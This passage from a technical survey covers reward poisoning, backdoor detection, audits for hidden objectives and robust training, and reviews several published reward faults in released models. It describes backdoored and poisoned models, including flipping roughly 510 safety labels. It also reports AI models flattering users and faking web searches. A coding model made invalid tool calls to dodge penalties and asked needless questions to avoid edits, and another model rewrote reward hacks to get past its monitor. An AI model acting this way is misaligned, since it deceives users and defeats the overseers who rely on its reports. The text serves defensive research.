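Another approach is to compare a reward model's internal states on the two responses in each pair. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each internal state of the reward model as a combination of 64 features from a list of 16,384. People can interpret many such features. The one that differed most between preferred and rejected responses was active on harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

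Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the most distinctive features were to safety, and kept 32 of them. They then gave each preference pair a score, which was higher the more the preferred response activated safe features and the less it activated unsafe ones, compared with the rejected response. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to see how much damage a few chosen flips could do. In a separate experiment, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. The table gives the new reward models' scores on a standard safety test.

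| Change to the preference data | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% of labels flipped at random | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| 0.5% of labels flipped, highest-scoring pairs | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% of pairs removed, lowest-scoring | 94.2 | 96.5 |

About 510 chosen flips lowered the models' safety scores by 8 to 9 points. Their scores on ordinary conversation fell by 0.3 points in one case and rose by 1.7 in the other, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the drop in safety.

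The removal test showed that the low-scoring pairs were of poor quality, but it used ordinary data with no planted flips, so it does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for poisoning. In principle, the method should find the flips that Shi and colleagues made, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses the sign of a pair's score and would move pairs from the top of the ranking to the bottom. This works only if the features come from a reward model that the developer trusts, and only for flips that affect safety. To find flips that promote a brand, the developer would need to have picked out features related to brands.

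Some tools search for biases without starting from a list of suspected ones. *UNMASK* (2026) analysed RewardBench2, a collection of human preference judgements, and recovered several biases that researchers had already found in reward models, such as sensitivity to length and formatting. In one of the collection's six parts, none of 95 candidate features was significant. That part may contain no bias, or it may contain one that the tool had no way to describe. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also looks for biases in reward models, and checks its explanations with counterfactual tests.

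Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* sorted about 260,000 public preference pairs by the concepts they involve. Training on them with DPO improved models in general but made them less resistant to certain harmful requests, which the data set's builders did not intend. This broad effect came from many genuine records, so a few hundred poisoned records in one slice would change the same kind of summary much less.

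### Tracing a behaviour to its records

Once a developer has noticed a bad behaviour, data attribution tries to identify the training records that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The method compares the model's internal activity before and after DPO on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then looks for training records associated with the same change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the top 30,000 records and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent.

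*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* then applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Removing 60,000 records did not reduce it, which suggests that the cause was spread thinly over the data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reported similar results with a wider range of methods. For most behaviours, removing the 10 per cent of documents that each method identified as causing the behaviour worked no better than removing documents at random. The methods did work when the researchers had deliberately mixed harmful data into benign data, and asking a language model to judge each record worked best.

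Poisoned data resembles that last case more than it resembles sycophancy, because an attacker with few records has to concentrate them. Attribution may therefore work better for poisoning than for behaviours that nobody planted, though the developer must still notice the behaviour first.

Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder, because the model writes its own training examples. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause and tested whether attribution could find it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model received a bonus for about half of the responses that contained a nonsense word, but only during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO updates. The bonus was known to be a real cause from an earlier, similar set-up, in which retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference.

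Three standard methods compare the update from each training step with the update that would produce the behaviour. Nautiyal used them to pick out the rewarded responses, and 38 to 42 per cent of the choices were right, compared with about 9 per cent by chance. Ranking the steps by the size of the update, ignoring the behaviour, did about as well and beat all three methods in two of three runs. This is because GRPO learns only from groups of responses whose scores differ, and the bonus made scores differ, so a large update showed that the bonus had been active without identifying the behaviour it rewarded.

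Nautiyal also tested whether attribution could distinguish responses with the behaviour from other responses to the same prompt. After a correction for fluency, the AUROC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a fresh set of responses from the second model, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A developer who ran the analysis only once could have concluded either that attribution can distinguish these responses or that it can't.

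Searching the training log for highly rewarded responses containing the nonsense word would have found nearly all the poisoned ones. This would not work for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no fixed wording.

### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

A developer may receive a finished model without its training records. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for this case that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner relies on three regularities that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat fragments of them. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output more predictable. Partial or corrupted versions of a trigger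 often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

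Most of the backdoors researchers have planted through preference labels and verifiable rewards make a model comply with harmful requests in general. The model's output therefore varies from request to request, which makes these backdoors harder for the scanner to detect. It is also unclear whether a model trained with false rewards memorises the poisoned prompts as strongly as one trained to imitate poisoned examples.

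Models do not always leak their poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 unprompted texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about fiction. Only one text was related to the backdoor. That text did stand out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a second model.

*ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for trigger-finding methods in which the defender knows which behaviour the attacker wants but not what triggers it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes tests on a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor, and searches were likely to find jailbreaks instead. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals even though nobody planted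 it, so finding one does not show that a model is poisoned.

Some detectors look for marks in the weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) produced no false alarms until the researchers tested it on six clean models trained with a different learning rate, two of which it flagged. Rescaling the weights removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. A false-alarm rate measured on models from one training recipe may not hold for another.

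Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers predicted from a model's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Researchers had built these models with known backdoors.

### Audits for planted objectives

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws it believed reward models have. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

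A single game of this kind can't measure false alarms. Measuring them would require also giving teams clean models and counting how often they reported an objective that wasn't there.

Researchers have since used the same model to test automated tools. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second, "honest" persona to the model. This persona stays inactive until the model has responded, then reports on the response with access to the model's internal states. It detected the reward hacking and named the flaw the model was exploiting.

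*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for internal activity that a set of reference models does not share. The researchers planted three objectives in two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. The features they found were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing its objective as when it was not, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely. But the researchers already knew which prompts brought out each objective, and compared them with prompts that did not. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would first have to find such prompts.

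### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In theory, no feasible test can reliably detect some backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability through a game, following earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues. A referee secretly chooses a clean or backdoored model and gives it to a tester, weights included. The backdoor is undetectable if, as models grow, no test that runs in feasible (polynomial) time keeps any advantage over guessing which model it is. Like the growth rates for attack costs, this definition describes a limit, so a backdoor that meets it might still be detectable in a model of a given size.

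The assumptions needed for an undetectable backdoor depend on what the tester can see. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, undetectable backdoors are possible as long as one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them. If the tester has the weights of a language model, the known construction needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Cryptographers believe this is possible, but such constructions are far too inefficient to use in practice.

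Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor into a much simpler kind of model and hid it from testers who can see the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents their result as a warning to clients who pay an untrusted company to train a model. In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training or writes the weights.

Someone who only alters labels has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) assumes that the rule deciding which prompts count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model the rule, anyone else with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training could not have planted it either. The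 argument also covers poisoned preference labels, because fitting the reward model and training the policy can be treated as one procedure.

Kaneko compared how well models learned a secret trigger rule with how well a defender could recover it, using supervised training on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied the rule. When the rule depended on one number, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers, neither the attacker's models nor the defender did better than guessing, although the models had memorised most of their training examples.

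The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of prompts that set off the backdoor. In another experiment, Kaneko's defender had to find such prompts by searching the poisoned model, whose backdoor activated only when the prompt contained every string in a set. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than it would with the attacker's own labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, it failed in most runs, even with 10,000 examples.

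## Faulty reward signals found after release

Researchers tested most of the detection tools in the previous section on problems they had planted. Companies have also published accounts of accidental reward faults in models already in use. Some of these faults got past every check before release, and one lasted through several generations of models.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The added signal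 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's account gives no weights for these signals, but an invented example shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer leads by

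2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

The flattering answer scores 0.4 points below the plain one when w is 0.2, but 0.2 points above it when w is 0.4. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. By the log-odds rule, the best policy would then choose the flattering answer over the plain one 2 per cent of the time when w is 0.2 and 88 per cent of the time when w is 0.4. In both cases, every rating could be genuine and correctly recorded.

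OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

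The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up clicks by flattering users would do well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for about five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, reports that the product had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

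### Goblins from one personality

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for both words to be included in the investigation of these complaints. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

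Users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs from the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher, and did so in 76.2 per cent of the data sets checked. The comparison was simple once the investigators knew which words to look for. Otherwise, they would have had to find one small preference among everything else the reward encouraged.

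A third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy, even though OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. If t marks the Nerdy instructions in the earlier formula for the log-odds of a triggered behaviour, a + b·t, then training mainly raised a, which applies to every prompt. This helps to explain why people noticed. A backdoor relies on a large b and a low a, so ordinary users rarely see the behaviour.

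The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised training, so a word that one round rewards can end up in the data for the next. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first investigation. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant",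 as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

### A reward for pretending to search

GPT-5.1 also used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information, a habit OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking made up most of the deceptive behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1 after release.

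Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a check that would have caught it. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and automatically search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They found calculator hacking when they applied this method to GPT-5.1 in retrospect. They consider this limited evidence because it covers only one behaviour, which was relatively common.

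OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes the behaviour among its checks before release, but it still became more common. Williams and colleagues measured 11 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. They had forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4, a figure they refined after its release but before looking at the results. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The original bug may not have caused the increase, but the forecast error shows that a test for a known problem can give false reassurance when the model's tools work differently in the test.

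### Missing penalties in a coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two faults in this process.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The discarded examples had no direct effect on the model, but training also made genuine failed attempts less likely, which presumably left more probability for invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

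Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made to users' code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of replies with edits fell. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users want their tasks done. This is plausible for a coding model that keeps asking questions, but GPT-4o's flattery pleased many of the people whose reactions OpenAI was measuring.

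### Rewards based on a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of misbehaviour. But if training rewards the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leaves out what a monitor needs to see. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the code that issues rewards.

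Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that this separation failed for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks were graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it.

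Users had no obvious way to notice this fault, because a model whose reasoning reveals less may still give the same answers. Such a model is also harder to check for other problems.

Before training, Anthropic checks tasks for exploitable rewards and for prompts that don't match their rewards. These checks found numerous problems but missed some. During training, it uses automated monitors to check the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's test on realistic examples of reward hacking, a key part of this monitoring flagged about 90 per cent of them often enough to count as a severe issue.

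Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought the detection rate below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40 per cent of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard for the monitor, because it does not train its models against the monitor. However, an insider who could query the monitor would be in a stronger position than a model in training.

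Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a much simpler check would probably have revealed the exposed reasoning. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood Research also describes a separate, earlier error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

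The chance that n random samples include at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the affected share. This gives very different results for faults of different sizes:

| Fault | Affected share | Chance that 100 samples include a case | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reasoning, Mythos Preview | about 8% of episodes | 99.98% | 36 |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | 0.035% of replies | 3.5% | about 8,500 |
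| Earlier exposed reasoning, Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% of samples | under 1% | over 30,000 |

These numbers apply only if the person reading the samples recognises the fault on sight, which is why they are far smaller than the millions of rewards needed to detect a slight shift in an average. Redwood Research adds that this person must know the reasoning is not supposed to be there. It says it is speculating about Anthropic's internal processes, but estimates that finding the larger error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours.

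### Accidents and deliberate attacks

These cases are a biased sample of faulty rewards, because undetected faults leave no public account. They show that small reward errors can spread beyond the situations where they arose and pass standard checks, but not how often this happens or how many such errors remain undiscovered.

Nobody was trying to hide these faults. GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary conversations, and the goblins appeared under every personality. An attacker who wanted a behaviour on only a few prompts would leave much less for users to report.

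In their audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 conversations. They designed the audit to find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies, so rarer kinds might escape notice. The threshold assumes that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared ten times in the sample. A behaviour that required a secret trigger might not appear even once. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through Codex or other companies' software.

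None of the companies attributes its fault to an attacker, so their reports contain no confirmed case of deliberate reward poisoning in a released large model. This doesn't prove that none has occurred. The attacks on language models described in earlier sections were all experiments by researchers.

Anthropic writes that it has measures against deliberate corruption of its training data but cannot definitively rule it out. The company treats the absence of dangerous hidden goals in its earlier models as some evidence that a new model, trained in a similar way, will not have them either. But poisoned data could make the new model differ sharply from the earlier ones, and their good record would then be weak evidence about it.

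## Training methods that tolerate corrupted rewards

A developer who may not find every false reward can choose a learner that performs only slightly worse when some rewards are false. Such learners exist for bandit problems, and theorists know almost exactly how much a given amount of contamination must worsen their performance. The methods for preference data mostly protect a model's average performance, which a small targeted attack barely changes.

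### Bandits that allow for false rewards

Active arm elimination is a bandit algorithm that tries the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker can defeat it by falsifying rewards in a number of early rounds proportional to log T. The learner then drops the best arm and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

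Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, begin by widening the intervals. If total contamination is at most C, it can shift the average of N rewards by at most C/N. The learner therefore uses

average reward after N tries ± ( √(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N )

and, with probability at least 1 − δ, never drops the best arm. The extra width delays every decision. Suppose the news site chooses between headlines A and B, which half and 40 per cent of visitors would click on. With a million visitors, δ at 0.05 and observed click rates that match the true ones, the delay costs the following:

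| Contamination the site allows for | Showings of B before the site drops it | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,280 | 728 |
| 100 | 10,910 | 1,091 |
| 1,000 | 36,240 | 3,624 |

The site loses these clicks even if nobody attacks it, and it has to guess C in advance. To avoid both problems, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers. In each round the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that layer chooses an arm and learns from the reward. Layer 10 runs in one round out of 1,024 on average, so if the attacker cannot tell when it will run, only about one unit of a contamination of 1,024 reaches that layer. The layers that run rarely therefore learn from almost clean data, and when one of them drops an arm, every layer that runs more often must drop it too.

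Across a million visitors, however, layer 10 runs only about 980 times, far too few to tell A from B. The guarantee also multiplies C by the number of arms and divides it by the gap between them, so it weakens when there are many arms or when the arms are close.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removes the division by the gap. Its algorithm never drops an arm permanently. It runs in epochs of increasing length and sets how often to try each arm using the gaps measured in the previous epoch. An arm with a measured gap of Δ̂ is tried about λ/Δ̂² times, where λ is a constant.

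Suppose contamination of C falls in an epoch of N rounds. It shifts the measured averages by an amount of order C/N, and the next epoch has at most order K·N rounds. The resulting loss is of order K·N × C/N, or K·C, and the false data have little influence on later epochs. Total regret is therefore of order

K·C + Σ (log T / Δᵢ)

up to a further, smaller logarithmic factor. The constants in the proof are large. For three headlines, a million visitors and δ at 0.05, λ is about 9,400. After 570,000 visitors, the site would still have shown headline C, the worst of the three, about 177,000 times, compared with 197,000 for A.

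No algorithm can reduce the loss below order C, where C is the total contamination. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, which takes C units of contamination on average. Each arm is then equally likely to pay 1 or 0, so the learner can only guess. It picks the worse arm in about half of these rounds and loses about C. Knowing C in advance does not help, but Rangi and colleagues avoid this limit by using verified rewards, which the next section covers.

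### Why cheap attacks still work

In an earlier example, UCB lost about 500,000 in reward under contamination of about 100, which is far more than a loss of order C. This is partly because UCB makes no allowance for false rewards, but the timing of the attack also matters. The attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model knows how likely the learner is to pick each arm, but must choose the false rewards before the learner picks. To keep headline A looking bad, that attacker has to falsify A's reward in nearly every round, including the many rounds in which the site shows something else. Jun and colleagues' attacker waits for the pick and falsifies the reward only when the site shows A.

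*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies what a learner can achieve against an attacker who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward. The attacker sees the outcome of any random draw, so picking layers or arms at random no longer helps. Wider confidence intervals do help if the learner knows an upper bound on C. The table compares regret in each case, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors.

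| When the attacker acts | Does the learner know C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | No | log T/Δ + K·C |
| After the pick | Yes | log T/Δ + K·C |
| After the pick | No | √(K·T) + K·C² |

With two arms and a million rounds, a learner can lose at most a million, and the last expression passes that when C reaches about 700. Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner that doesn't know C can keep regret close to log T against this attacker.

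Knowing C only raises the amount of contamination an attacker needs to take over the learner. As the section on bandits explained, that amount is about equal to the learner's normal regret. The site that allows for contamination of 1,000 loses about 3,600 clicks when no one attacks it, and an attacker can still control it with contamination of that order. More protection therefore means a larger permanent loss.

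The results for attackers who decide on their corruptions in advance apply better to annotators and data suppliers than to an insider who can see and alter each score.

### Exploiting an economical attacker

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to a table of rewards, measured by the sum of squared changes, that puts a target policy ahead of every other policy by a chosen margin. They put no limit on contamination. Every policy that the attacker had to hold back ends up exactly that margin behind the target, which leaves a trace of the attack.

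Suppose headlines A, B and C have true click rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and an attacker edits the rates to put C ahead by 0.1. The smallest edit changes them to 0.333, 0.333 and 0.433. A defender sees that A and B are both exactly 0.1 behind C and infers that A's and B's true rates may be higher and C's lower. The defender then chooses the policy with the best worst case, which here is to show each headline a third of the time. The site gets a true click rate of 0.367, compared with 0.2 if it had trusted the edited rates and 0.5 if it had known the true ones.

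In general, the defence policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as it appears to earn under the altered ones. To compute it, the defender has to assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin. In simulations with 9 and 18 states, the defence beat the target policy whenever this limit was high enough. If the limit is too low, the defence adopts the target policy. If the limit is too high and nobody has attacked, the defender may abandon the best policy. Random noise also hides the ties, and Banihashem and colleagues found that noise added after the attack made the defence less effective. They leave larger problems, which can't be represented in a table, for future work.

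### Preference data with a corrupted share

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect a preference data set and rewrite any fraction ε of it, including the responses. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the 1 − ε share of pairs that it explains best, and ignore the rest.
2. List all the reward models that remain plausible, given that some of the data may be false.
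3. Choose the policy that does best if the least favourable of these models is true.

The guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward can fall below a good policy's, and this limit depends on what the data cover. If the pairs vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows as √ε or as the fourth root of ε. Ignoring constants, the limits for 1 per cent corruption are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32 respectively. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) obtains the first two rates for several interacting learners.

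Full coverage is a demanding condition for a language model. The theorem requires the variation in the least-covered direction to be, in suitable units, at least five times ε, the fraction of pairs that are corrupted. A reward model may have 4,096 features, in which case that direction can have at most 1/4,096 of the total variation. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, which limits the total variation, the theorem applies only when at most about 0.02 per cent of pairs are corrupted. It also requires linear rewards and a known ε. Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

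*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) measures corruption by the number of flipped labels. The learner receives one comparison per episode, and the attacker sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner knows that the attacker can flip at most C labels in E episodes. It gives less weight to comparisons with unfamiliar features, where a single false label would change its estimates most.

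Ni and Lai's learner also maximises the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, because a good overall average can hide severe losses in a few cases. Up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, its regret is of order

(d/κ)·√(E/α) + d·C/(κ·α)

where d is the number of features and κ measures how strongly preferences respond to small differences in reward. Take ten features, κ at 0.2 and 100 flips in a million episodes. If α is 1, so that the learner maximises the ordinary average, the second term is 5,000, or 0.005 per episode. If α is 0.01, it is 500,000, or 0.5 per episode. In experiments with four kinds of attack, weighting the comparisons consistently reduced regret. But the learner must plan over all the states of its environment before each episode, which would be impractical for text.

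### Correcting for random flips

Methods that developers can apply directly to language models tend to treat false labels as random errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that each label flips with the same known probability ε. If ℓ(label) is the usual DPO loss for a pair and ℓ(reversed) the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε)·ℓ(label) − ε·ℓ(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

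On average over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The term for the reversed label cancels, leaving a factor of (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. This factor equals J, the measure of verifier quality, when both of the verifier's error rates are ε.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows the chance that a preference label is flipped to vary from pair to pair and trains a second model to estimate it. With unlimited data, the corrected loss has the same best solution as the ordinary loss on clean labels. The second model is guaranteed to learn quickly only if the initial reward model or policy already reflects people's true preferences.

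*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspicious preference pairs less weight. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs after randomly flipping 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels. The resulting models won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 per cent of comparisons, respectively, against a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. At most half of the pairs that the method flagged had been flipped, so it reduces their weight instead of reversing their labels.

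*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) makes no assumption about how label errors are distributed. Its method still performed well with 30 per cent of labels corrupted, but the tests were on robot control.

These tests involve far more false labels than the attacks described earlier, some of which needed 1 per cent or less. But random flips are much easier to tolerate, because true labels on similar prompts outnumber them.

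### Complete failure in a small slice

A model can meet a guarantee on average loss and still fail on every prompt in a small slice. Suppose each failure has a loss of 1 and the guarantee limits the average loss to 0.01. A model that fails on every prompt in a slice containing 0.1 per cent of all prompts, and on no others, has an average loss of 0.001, a tenth of the limit.

A tighter guarantee would not necessarily help. If that slice also makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data, and an attacker flips every label in it, ε is 0.001. A guarantee proportional to ε, with a constant of 1, allows an average loss of 0.001, which is the loss from complete failure in the slice. A guarantee proportional to √ε would allow 0.032, enough for complete failure in a slice 32 times as large.

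If every label in a slice of the data is flipped, the slice looks just like honest data from people with the opposite preferences on those prompts. A training method cannot tell the two apart from those labels alone, so it has to rely on what it learned from other prompts or on labels from a trusted source. The same difficulty appears in Gupta and colleagues' two-arm proof.

The correction for random flips makes matters slightly worse. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards a recorded label with a strength equal to the probability s that the model gives to the opposite label. The corrected loss pushes with strength

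s + ε/(1 − 2ε)

The extra push moves the model in the right direction when most labels on similar prompts are true. If every label in a group of similar prompts is false, it makes the model learn the false preference faster. With ε at 0.1, the push adds 0.125 to a strength that starts at 0.5 for a model with no preference.

Mandal and colleagues ignore the pairs that the reward model fits worst, which works only if false pairs fit worse than honest ones. Once the model has fitted a slice of the data in which every label is false, it rates those labels as likely, and the method discards difficult honest pairs instead. Wu and colleagues' poisoned records were also easier to fit than clean ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* selects pairs by their impact on training, which avoids this mistake.

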